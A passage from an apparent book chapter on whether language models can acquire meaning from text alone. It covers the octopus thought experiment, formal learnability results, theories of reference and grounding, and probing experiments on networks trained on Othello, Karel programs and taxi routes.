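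Harnad's own version requires more than plugging in a camera. He complained in 1990 that people who want to connect a symbol system to the world "in the right way" treat the hardest part as a detail. He remarked that if every entry in the Chinese dictionary were already connected to the world, nobody would much need the definitions. In a 2003 encyclopedia entry, also called *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, he holds that picking out what a word refers to is not just computation, because it depends on the physical system that does it. He therefore wants a stricter test than conversation, in which a robot would have to live among people for a lifetime without anyone being able to tell it from them.

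He doesn't think even this would guarantee meaning. The robot might recognise hamburgers, order them and talk about them while feeling nothing. In 2012 he argued that the missing element would be feeling, including the feeling of understanding, and he sees no way for anyone to find out whether the robot had it.

This is a stricter requirement than the modest definition used for the railway message. A robot that heard TRAIN IS ON TIME, went to the platform and recognised the train would have a strong claim to understand the message under the modest definition, whether or not it felt anything. Searle, who tied understanding to consciousness in his later work, would not have accepted that definition.

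## The octopus on the telegraph cable: learning from text alone

The reader of the Chinese dictionary had only definitions to learn from. A language model also learns from stories, quarrels, recipes and letters, and from far more of them than anyone could read in a lifetime. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that the extra text makes no difference in principle, because a system that learns only from the form of a language cannot learn what the language means. Their best-known argument is a story about an octopus.

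Two English speakers, A and B, are on separate islands and chat regularly by telegraph over an undersea cable. A hugely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening long enough, it can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. Eventually it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as if it were B.

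The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, wires B detailed instructions, and asks how it worked and how to improve it. The octopus has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but B often answered "Cool idea, great job!" when A mentioned similar things, so the octopus sends that. According to Bender and Koller, A may be quite satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply herself. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would now give itself away, because a useful answer requires connecting words with things.

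### Form and intent

Bender and Koller define *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on paper or pulses in a cable. They define *meaning* as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of *communicative intents*. Each pair in M matches an expression with something a speaker could intend to convey by it, and understanding means getting from the expression to the intent.

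If A wires "It's getting dark", the conventional meaning of the sentence concerns the light where she is, but she may intend it as a hint that she wants to stop for the night. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces this distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them to the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice. The octopus knows neither meaning and has noticed only that B usually answers "Good night". Bender and Koller argue that a learner who sees only E cannot find out which pairs belong to M, because intents concern things outside language, such as bears and bedtimes.

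Bender and Koller make the same point about programming. They imagine a model of any kind, trained for any length of time on all the well-formed Java code that people have published, without a compiler or any inputs or outputs. The model is then shown a program and asked what it prints. It may have seen `System.out.println(2 + 3);` a thousand times, but the 5 appears only when somebody runs the code. Bender and Koller think it unreasonable to expect the right answer. They note a complication, however, because published code often contains *unit tests*, short checks in which programmers write down what a piece of code should produce.

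Searle imagined himself receiving a finished rulebook, learning nothing from it, and giving perfect answers. The octopus works out its own rules from examples, as a language model does, and Bender and Koller expect it to fail because it learns only from text. It is a thinking creature with a life in the sea, so its failure can't come from being made of the wrong material or merely running a program. Their objection would not apply to an octopus that could climb ashore and watch A using the word "coconut".

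### Advice about a bear

Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus would visibly fail is separate from their claim that it learns no meaning. A learner could fail for lack of practice, and it could succeed without understanding anything, as Searle does in the Chinese room.

The prediction has not held up for language models. When Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2, an early model, its replies were useless. Three years later, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observed in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models often gave plausible answers to questions about building a coconut catapult. A chatbot of 2026 will explain how to build the catapult and advise someone armed with a few sticks not to run from a bear.

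The prediction that the octopus couldn't help A against the bear was doubtful even for the octopus. The real B couldn't fight the bear either, and could only send advice. Giving useful advice takes knowledge of how bears behave and what people can do with sticks, all of which can be learned from text. Only A has to recognise the bear. The octopus needed to overhear more conversation, because if A and B had never mentioned bears it would have nothing to go on. A language model has been trained on bear-safety advice, so its success doesn't show that an octopus limited to one cable would manage, but Bender and Koller meant the story to apply to models of any size.

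Chatbots are also no longer pure cases of learning from text. Looking back on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that models could by then handle other media and use tools. But GPT-3, trained only on text, could already summarise articles, translate and explain jokes.

Other failures lasted longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes models that could name a celebrity's parent but often couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent. The models had no difficulty when both facts were in the prompt, so the problem was how training had stored them. In research from 2025, models correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it, in ways that no person who could give the definition would. These failures are good reasons to doubt that such a model had a firm grasp of the concept. But they are poor evidence for Bender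 and Koller's diagnosis, because rhyme is entirely a matter of words and doesn't require having seen the things the words refer to.

Coelho Mollo and Millière repair the story by supposing that A might never notice the change. The octopus is then in a position much closer to Searle's, because its answers sound right but nobody is sure whether they mean anything to it. Sceptics who accept this version can no longer point to bad answers, so they need an argument about meaning itself. Specialists were split early on. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

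### What a learner can get from assertions

Bender and Koller's complication about unit tests led to a mathematical treatment of the problem. A programmer who writes `x = 3` and then `assert x == 3` tells the computer to stop with an error unless x is 3. Programmers write assertions that they expect to hold, so a learner who sees thousands of them has evidence about what the code does. Ordinary sentences can provide the same kind of evidence. Someone who says "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" asserts that two descriptions fit one animal, and people mostly try to say true things.

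Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked what an ideal learner could learn from such evidence. Their learner may ask any finite number of questions about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, meaning the text before and after the expression, and it always gets the correct answer. It must give every expression a code, so that a program given two codes and a context can tell whether the expressions have the same value there. Merrill and colleagues call this *emulating* the language's meaning.

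The learner can do it for any language that is *strongly transparent*, which means that an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. Sums written with digits and a plus sign are an example. To find the code for 2+6, the learner

1. lists all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first: the empty string, then 0, 1, 2 and so on;
2. asks about each in turn whether it has the same value as 2+6;
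3. stops at the first "yes" and uses that string's position in the list as the code.

The answer is "no" for the empty string and for 0 to 7, and "yes" for 8. The empty string has position 0, so 8 has position 9, and the code is 9. The sum 4+4 also gets 9, while 5+2 gets 8. Expressions with equal values always get equal codes, and the search always ends because the list eventually reaches the expression itself. A similar method works for other relations, such as whether one sentence follows from another, although the codes then become long tables of answers.

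So for simple languages, enough assertions give the learner the missing outputs. It could print 8 when shown 2+6, which is what Bender and Koller asked of the Java model. But it has sorted expressions into groups without learning that the groups are numbers, and its own label for eight is 9. The learner is a little like the people who mastered clock arithmetic in letters without suspecting that it was arithmetic.

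The method fails when an expression's value can depend on its context, as with variables in programs and pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues show this by constructing a family of languages. In simplified form, each program contains a function that checks whether some number n, written in the program, is less than a fixed number called LIMIT. The program ends by printing either the function's result or the word True. LIMIT is the same in all programs of one language, but the learner doesn't know its value, and it may be infinite. Suppose the learner asks whether the function's result equals True when n is 5, 80 and 1,000, and is told "yes" every time.

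| n | Result if LIMIT is 1,001 | Result if LIMIT is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | True | True |
| 80 | True | True |
| 1,000 | True | True |
| 1,001 | False | True |

The answers so far fit both columns, so the learner must produce the same codes in both cases and will be wrong about 1,001 in one of them. Asking about larger numbers leads to the same problem further down the table. The English counterpart begins "There is a number" and goes on to say that n "is less than it".

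Merrill and colleagues think the result strengthens Bender and Koller's case, and they expect natural language to be harder still, though they don't claim to have proved this. I think it supports the case less than it seems to, because the theorem does not separate text from experience. A learner who could run the programs would do no better, since each run would show only whether one particular n is below LIMIT, which the assertions already reveal. The learner fails because it can make only finitely many observations, and the range of numbers it must cover may have no end. If n can't exceed a million, twenty well-chosen questions are enough. The definition also allows no mistakes, a standard few English speakers would meet.

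Real text also falls short of the ideal because its authors disagree. Merrill and colleagues consider a learner who is told "same" whenever at least one author gives two sentences the same truth value. If Ann and Bob both reject both sentences, the learner is told "same". If Ann rejects both but Bob accepts the second, the learner is still told "same" because of Ann, even though someone now accepts the second sentence and no one accepts the first. However many such answers the learner gets, it can't tell the two situations apart. A real reader can often do better by noticing who wrote what.

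### The postage stamp

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject Bender and Koller's starting point, that meaning depends on something outside language. They defend conceptual role semantics, the theory Block favoured for the symbols in people's heads, and apply it to language models.

Their best example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of gummed paper, but a stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or be larger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use a scent. Most people would recognise all of these as stamps without having considered them before, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. On this view, the word's meaning lies in its links to *pay*, *letter* and *deliver*, so when credit cards changed what counts as paying, the meaning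 of *stamp* changed too. People can also understand terms for things that don't exist, such as "perpetual motion machine", and can reason about where a king of San Francisco would live.

If meaning consists of such links, text is a good place to find them, since people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare recovering the links from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They concede that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut, but they count reference as one optional part of a concept's role. In their view, the octopus lacks part of the meaning of *coconut*, as someone who has never heard of H₂O lacks part of the meaning of *water*.

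There is some evidence that text does carry these links. Van Duijn and colleagues report work showing that the colour words in text-only models are arranged much as colours are in human perception. In other experiments, researchers drew a grid in text characters and gave GPT-3 a few examples of words like *left* and *north*. It then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled it. GPT-3 seems to have already had the relations among the directions and to have needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid, much as Ventris needed a few guessed sounds for his grid of Linear B signs. Similarly, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, note that people born blind learn from conversation what animals look like, and agree with sighted people about most of it, with colour the main exception.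 But they can build on touch and hearing, which a text-only model lacks.

Conceptual roles can't be the whole of meaning for every word. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, both populations drew the same conclusions from the word *water*, yet they were talking about different liquids. A model that captured every link between *water* and other words would still miss this difference. Piantadosi and Hill's view is compatible with this example because they allow reference a part in some concepts.

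A harder objection concerns the words the theory handles best, such as *and*. A conceptual role theorist can say that anyone who passes from "A" and "B" to "A and B", and back again, means *and*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that this pattern is only a template, which an electronic gate follows too. The pattern means *and* only if A and B are already statements that can be true or false, and nobody has yet shown that a model's sentences are. The clerk's table raised the same problem, but her two signs had no other links, while a model's *and* is tied to an enormous web of other words. Logic alone doesn't rule out a second reading of that whole web, but nobody has produced one.

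Most versions of conceptual role semantics also include more than words. A concept's role may cover what a person does because of it, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories built on inference need some contact with the world, as when someone points and says "this is a cat". If so, the theory agrees with Bender and Koller that text leaves something out, but differs on how much meaning remains in the text.

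### Words with a history

People often talk successfully about things they know next to nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe Luke, who is taking a logic class and has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, saying that he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Gödel proved it. When Luke texts this to a friend, he says something false about Peano, although the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence as they walked, they would have said nothing about anyone.

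According to Kripke and Putnam, the difference lies in where the words come from. Luke got the name from people who got it from other people, in a chain that goes back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still talks about elms when she says "elm", because others in her community can tell them apart. A language model gets its words from the same community. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that its training text is more than bare form, because the strings have histories that tie them to things, whether or not the model has access to those histories.

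Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's lack of experience is no reason to deny that its words refer, because Luke has no experience of Peano either. They say we should ask instead whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They do not claim that its words do refer. Their question, whether a model's words refer, is also narrower than Bender and Koller's, which was whether a learner could discover what words refer to.

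Even if they are right, someone can produce words that refer to things without understanding those words. The US Navy's kana operators typed pages that referred to real ships, though the operators didn't know it. Searle's 汉堡 refers to hamburgers. The octopus's "coconut" may refer to coconuts, but that wouldn't help the octopus find one. Luke does understand his sentence to some extent, but that is because he knows what people are and what it means to prove something.

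Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject even this. They quote Kripke's condition that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Intentions also determine which meaning of an ambiguous word a speaker has in mind. If Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window", most people would call what she said false, even though the sentence is true if "bat" means a cricket bat. They argue that a model has no such intentions, so there is no fact about which kind of bat its sentences are about.

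Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated the point about intentions. They argue that the required intention must be slight, since young children refer to things without any thoughts about reference, and they leave open whether a model could have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a model can't, and much of their case is about engineering. A model gives each token of its text a number, and tokens need not match words. "Bat" gets the same number in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket. That is true of the input, but Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how the model then computes representations that depend on the surrounding text, so the two uses of "bat" can have different representations a few steps later. Having such representations doesn't amount to having an intention, but it removes Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reason for thinking that the model can't separate the two uses.

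They also reject a comparison by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who point out that a photocopy of a book has a meaning although the copier intends nothing. They reply that a copier preserves the author's words, while a model makes up new sentences. They then imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. If the statistics stayed the same, they argue, the model would end up the same, so it can't be sensitive to what the sentences mean. This argument depends largely on the statistics staying the same, but a long enough text usually exposes a changed meaning, as with the Welsh fish. Only a carefully matched change of meaning, like the one from water to XYZ, would leave the text as it was.

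Hattiangadi and Schoubye think readers supply the meaning. Someone who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and reads that a bat can, takes "bat" to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be useless. They call this *ersatz meaning* and compare it to reading a sentence in an ant's trail. Bender and Koller said much the same about A and her catapult. But a reader learns nothing new about bats from an ant's trail, while people regularly learn new facts from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this and leave open how it happens.

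### What would tie a model's states to the world

Even someone who thinks that words inherit their reference may want to know whether anything *inside* a model is about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the *vector grounding problem*, since models compute with lists of numbers where Harnad's programs had symbols. They found researchers using "grounding" for five different things:

- a connection between a representation and a thing in the world;
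- a connection between a word and sights, sounds or movements;
- a connection between a word and other words;
- agreement between speakers about what they are discussing;
- a connection to a store of facts, such as a database.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only a connection with things in the world bears on the grounding problem. They think Harnad's remedy fails because linking *horse* to a stored image ties one representation to another and doesn't explain what makes the image an image of a horse. On their view, adding a camera to a language model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Searle said something similar about the robot, but he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, while Coelho Mollo and Millière think a text-only model might connect to the world in the way grounding requires.

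The version of their paper published in February 2026 sets two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the job of doing so. A footprint meets only the first condition. It carries information about whoever made it, but it has no job and so can't be in error. A fuel gauge meets both, because engineers chose the design for how well its needle tracks the fuel level, so the gauge is in error when the needle sticks.

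Training a model to predict text selects states that help with prediction. Developers then usually add a stage in which people compare the model's answers and the training favours the ones they prefer. Coelho Mollo and Millière put much of their hope in this stage. If people prefer an answer about the distance between two cities because it is correct, then a state that follows the real distance survives *because* it does so, as the fuel gauge did. The argument depends on what people reward. If raters don't look up the distance, they reward answers that sound right, and the training selects for that instead.

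Coelho Mollo and Millière are careful to say that a grounded state would not amount to understanding. Others doubt that they have got even that far. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that the connection with things is the relevant one and holds that the problem remains unsolved. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get round the problem by drawing on text that people have already grounded. They compare two routes from a question h to a set of claims about the world. P_human(h) contains the claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) contains those a reader would draw from the model's answer. The model has done well when

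P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, when it adds nothing that the person couldn't have found. Anything extra is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. The person also has a further route that the model lacks, because if she is unsure what colour snow is, she can go and look.

This describes well where a model's knowledge comes from. It doesn't by itself show that second-hand knowledge is an inferior kind of knowledge, since everything Luke knows about Peano is also second-hand. The sceptic's better point is that Luke can connect it to plenty of first-hand knowledge, while a model trained on text has none.

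Models that act may be acquiring a little evidence about what words mean. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a program that deletes a file and then can't open it, which gives it a kind of evidence about *delete* that the octopus never had about *coconut*. This evidence mostly arrives as more text, and it changes the model only if developers later train on it. That may not matter much for a word like *file*, since files are already inside the computer. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no experiment on whether acting in this way changes how a model represents such words.

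## Networks trained only on game moves or programs

Since 2022 several groups have tested Bender and Koller's claim that a learner cannot get meaning from form alone. They train a network on symbols whose subject is simple and completely known, such as the moves of a board game. They then record the numbers the network computes and check whether these represent that subject.

### What a probe can show

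Researchers usually study these networks with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal state. Suppose a network has just processed the twentieth move of a game, and one of its layers now holds 512 numbers. A researcher wants to know whether those numbers indicate if a certain square is black, white or empty. She gives the probe a set of 512 weights for each of the three options. The probe multiplies the numbers by each set of weights, adds up the products, and selects the option with the largest total. A computer adjusts the weights on thousands of positions for which she has the right answer, and she then tests the probe on new positions. This probe is *linear* because it only multiplies by weights and adds. A nonlinear probe is itself a small network.

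Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, lists three standard reasons why a high probe score may mean little. A powerful probe may learn to do the task itself. Probes can also score well on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. And a network may contain information that it never uses, just as the handwriting in a ledger shows who kept it but doesn't affect the totals.

The objections are serious because a network calculates its internal state from its input, so the state can't contain more information about the board than the list of moves does. That list already determines the board completely. Even a network that merely stored the moves would contain the board in a sense, and a clever enough probe could work it out. Garg therefore compares each score with a floor, which is what simple facts about the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could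 do with the whole input:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

### Othello from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, the disc on D5 turns black. White can reply at C4, C6 or E6, and a reply at C6 turns the disc on D5 white again.

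The written record of this opening is just "C5 C6". It omits D5, which has changed colour twice, and who made which move. Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in such records. They gave each of the sixty playable squares an arbitrary number, so the network had no information that C4 is next to C5, or that there was a board. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves.

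The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, and the version trained on championship games 5.17%. Before training, the rate was 93.29%. To check that the network had not simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy chose an illegal move 0.02% of the time.

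Making legal moves is weak evidence that a network keeps track of the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect Four with columns a thousand discs high. A player may drop a disc into any column that isn't full, so a program that picks one of the seven columns at random would choose a legal move more than 99% of the time.

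Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to read the colour of every square. The table shows the share of squares the probes got wrong at each network's best layer.

| | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A probe can get three-quarters of the squares right even on an untrained network, so only accuracy beyond that is evidence of what the network learned. Training the network greatly improved the nonlinear probe's accuracy but hardly improved the linear probe's, so a sceptic could suspect that the nonlinear probe was working out part of the board itself.

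Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of that doubt by changing the labels. Their probe had to tell whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. With these labels, a linear probe got 99.6% of the squares right. The old labels had failed because a disc that is "mine" is black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe, which only weighs and adds, can't switch the meaning of a number from turn to turn. The new labels also suit Othello because its rules are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues conclude that a network may not use the categories that seem natural to a researcher. When Garg checked the result in 2026, a linear probe scored 0.99 and recovered 92% of the distance between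 floor and ceiling.

### Changing a disc inside the network

The remaining objection was that the network might not use this information. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal values partway through its calculation and checked whether its predictions changed.

After Black opens at C5, D5 is black and White can play C4, C6 or E6. Suppose a researcher changes the numbers until the probe reads D5 as white, but leaves the record of moves alone. On the altered board, C6 becomes illegal, while B5, D3 and F5 become legal. No legal game can reach this board in one move. If the network uses the board to choose its moves, it should now favour the new squares and avoid C6.

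Li and colleagues ran a thousand such tests on boards that legal play can reach and a thousand on boards that it can't, and counted the moves the network wrongly included or left out. A network that ignored the change would have averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the others. Othello-GPT averaged 0.12 and 0.06. The researchers had to repeat the change in several layers, because if they changed only one, the next layer could restore the original disc from the record. Nanda and colleagues got an equally good result with a simpler method, adding the probe's own weights for "mine" or "yours" to the network's numbers.

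This is much better evidence than a probe score, because if the probe had computed the board itself, the researchers could not have used it to control the network's moves.

### A robot on a grid

Bender and Koller predicted that a model trained only on published code could not work out what a program prints. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested a related case with Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid. They used five commands: `move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `pickMarker` and `putMarker`. A robot that starts facing north and carries out `move`, `turnRight`, `move` ends one square north and one square east of its starting point, facing east.

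The network was trained on 500,000 examples, each with five pairs of grids written as text, followed by a program that turned the first grid of every pair into the second. The examples did not include the intermediate grids produced as the program ran. The network's only task was to predict the next piece of text.

For the first half of training, the network produced repetitive programs. At one point it answered every problem with nine `pickMarker` commands in a row. In the third quarter its programs became much more varied, but only 25% of them worked. In the last quarter the variety stayed about the same, while the share of working programs rose to 92.4%. Jin and Rinard call these last two stages the acquisition of syntax and of semantics.

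While the network was writing a program, they used probes to try to read the robot's position relative to the start, its direction, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. In the second half of training, the probes' scores rose along with the share of programs that worked. The best probe scored 82.3% for the robot's current state, well below the figure for the Othello board.

Jin and Rinard ran a control to test whether the network had only stored the commands and the probe had learned to carry them out. They kept the network and its programs but changed what the commands meant, for instance by swapping left and right, so that the robot in the example would end up to the west. Then they trained new probes to read the new path off the same internal numbers. If the network had only stored the commands, the new path should be as easy to read as the old one.

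| Score for the current state | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer probe | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer probe | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The real meanings were always easier to read than the reassigned ones, which supports Jin and Rinard, but less decisively than it seems to. When they reassigned all the commands, four of the five turned the robot, whereas only two do in real Karel. The robot's direction then changes more often, so it might be harder for a probe to track, regardless of what the network contains. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, since a mirror-image path is about as hard to follow as the original, but it also produced the smallest drops, under two points for the strongest probe.

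Jin and Rinard also suggest that the network represents what the program will do next before it writes the commands, but the evidence is thin. Guessing that the robot's state would stay the same was right 83.9% of the time one command ahead, more often than any of the probes. Two commands ahead, only the strongest probe was more accurate than this guess, at 77.3% compared with 75.6%.

The experiment answers only part of Bender and Koller's argument. They considered a model that had no inputs or outputs to learn from, whereas this network saw five pairs of input and output grids with every program. But they also claimed that such examples would help only a learner whose designers had equipped it to interpret them, and this network's designers had not done that.

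### Routes through Manhattan

A network can pass both kinds of test, predicting well and containing readable information, and still have no consistent model of what it is predicting. Vafa and colleagues showed this with taxi journeys in Manhattan. They turned each journey into a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "East" and "North", and trained networks to predict the next direction. The network trained on shortest routes nearly always predicted a legal turn, and it found the shortest path between two new points 97% of the time. A probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activations 91% of the time.

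Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the network treated different routes to the same intersection as ending in the same place. Two taxis at one intersection with the same destination can continue in the same ways, whichever routes they took to get there. The network's predictions reflected this in only a tenth of cases. When the researchers drew the street map that its directions implied, some streets ran in impossible directions and others had to pass over their neighbours on flyovers.

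They ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT, which behaved quite differently. The researchers replaced some of a network's moves or turns with other legal ones and let it continue. The next table shows the share of journeys or games that stayed legal to the end.

| Moves replaced | Taxis, shortest routes | Taxis, random routes | Othello, championship games | Othello, random games |
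|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% | 5% | 97% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% | 1% | 99% |

The networks trained on random moves did far better. Good players and efficient drivers cover only a small part of the possible positions and routes, so a network trained on them can learn shortcuts that fail elsewhere. Random training data doesn't guarantee an accurate map, though. The network trained on random taxi routes still failed half the tests of whether it treated the same place alike regardless of the route taken to it. For language models, the championship games may be the closer comparison, since people write for reasons rather than producing grammatical sentences at random. But human writing is vastly more varied than 140,000 games of Othello.

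### Rules of thumb

Researchers who traced Othello-GPT's calculations found that it works out the board position by combining many local rules. It can't replay the game from the start, as a person would, because it has eight layers of calculation and a game can last sixty moves. One rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule covers only that part of the board and is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct it.

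*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as working in two steps, updating the board and then using it to pick legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network sometimes computes the legal moves before it has computed the board correctly, and does so more often as the game goes on. They suggest that a simpler shortcut may be enough near the end, when any given empty square is more likely to be a legal move. The network still used the board in late positions, since changing a disc altered its predictions.

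Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured how well the network follows the rules over a whole game. The probability it gave to illegal moves grew as the game went on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Using probes, they could also distinguish illegal moves from legal ones, and could tell apart moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing and moves out of turn. They have not yet tested whether the network uses these distinctions.

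A patchwork of rules inside a network doesn't prevent it from behaving consistently, as the version trained on random games shows. The more serious evidence against a coherent model comes from an experiment on planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to give the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The network's answers fitted a different nonsensical formula in each of five samples of solar systems, such as

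force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × mass))

A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time. The test was hard in one respect, because the simulated planets were so much lighter than their suns that the planets' masses barely affected their paths. But three of the five formulas left out the distance between planet and sun, even though the network received plenty of evidence about it.

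Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello networks further to draw the board. The drawn boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true ones. They conclude that such networks recover "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. This doesn't contradict the probe results, because the experiment measures what a network relies on when it learns a new task, and the network may contain more information than it relies on.

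### Semantics or a richer syntax

Researchers often discuss these questions in terms of a "world model". According to *MetaOthello* (2026), many now use the term to mean an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. By that definition, the Othello-GPT trained on random games has a world model. People still disagree about whether having a world model gives the network's symbols meaning.

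Those who think the network's symbols have meaning can point out that the moves are about something. C5 stands for a square on a board, and whether a player may move there depends on the discs. The network contains numbers that vary with those discs, including the disc on D5, a square that never appears in the game record. These numbers can misrepresent the board, and when researchers make them do so, the network produces wrong moves. The numbers also seem to meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions for grounding, because they carry information about the discs and training preserved them for that reason.

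Yuan and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello and aligned the internal representations of one with those of another, with the method Conneau and colleagues had used to match English words with Italian ones. The representations matched closely, and Yuan and Søgaard call the result a counterexample to the claims of both Bender and Koller and Harnad. The match is good evidence that different networks arrive at the same structure, but it doesn't show that either network grasps what its symbols refer to. A translation manual can match Turkish sentences with Finnish ones, but someone who reads neither language couldn't learn from it that a sentence is about snow.

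Skeptics see these networks as learning a more elaborate kind of syntax. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb is *are* because it agrees with *keys*, not the nearer *cabinet*. To choose the right verb, a network has to track a structure that no single word shows, which linguists call syntax. The Othello board can also be seen as syntax, because it is the hidden structure that determines which moves may come next in a record. Searle could keep a grid of marks in his Chinese room, update it from the rulebook after every slip of paper, and reply only with legal moves, without suspecting that he was playing a game. His premise that syntax is not enough for semantics would survive. The 20 million random games also had no real board behind them, only a program's record of one.

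Like the clerk's table for *and* and *or*, the game records fit more than one interpretation. Rotating an Othello board by half a turn swaps A1 with H8, C5 with F4, and so on, but the starting discs look the same as before, and every legal game remains legal under the new names. A network trained on random games could therefore never learn which corner people call A1.

Knowing which corner of the board is which would not help anyone play better, so it is natural to reply that there is nothing there to find out. As with chess played on slips of paper, a procedure that tracks the position and makes legal moves has already captured most of the rules. Karel's robot is similar, since it exists only as a pattern in a computer. So for games and programs, the difference between representing the structure and representing the thing itself is small, and the two sides are partly disagreeing about what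 counts as "semantics".

Words like *hamburger* differ from Othello moves because people eat hamburgers as well as talk about them. Xie and Alanwar compare words to entries in a codebook. Text contains the entries and the relations among them, and people fill in the content from their senses. On this view, Othello-GPT shows how much a network can recover from the relations when there is very little other content to recover.

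The computer scientist Andrew Ng has argued from the Othello results that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT has acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. But it holds that this is no evidence that the finished network could discover the rules of a new game, because training produced the representation and the network only uses it.

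Extending the results to language is also difficult in practice. In each of these experiments, the researchers could compare the network's numbers with the complete truth, such as the colour of every square or the position of the robot. Nobody could list every fact about the events behind a newspaper article. A probe can check whether a model has recorded that a minister resigned, but researchers must first decide which facts to look for.

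## Language models given a cipher or a grammar book

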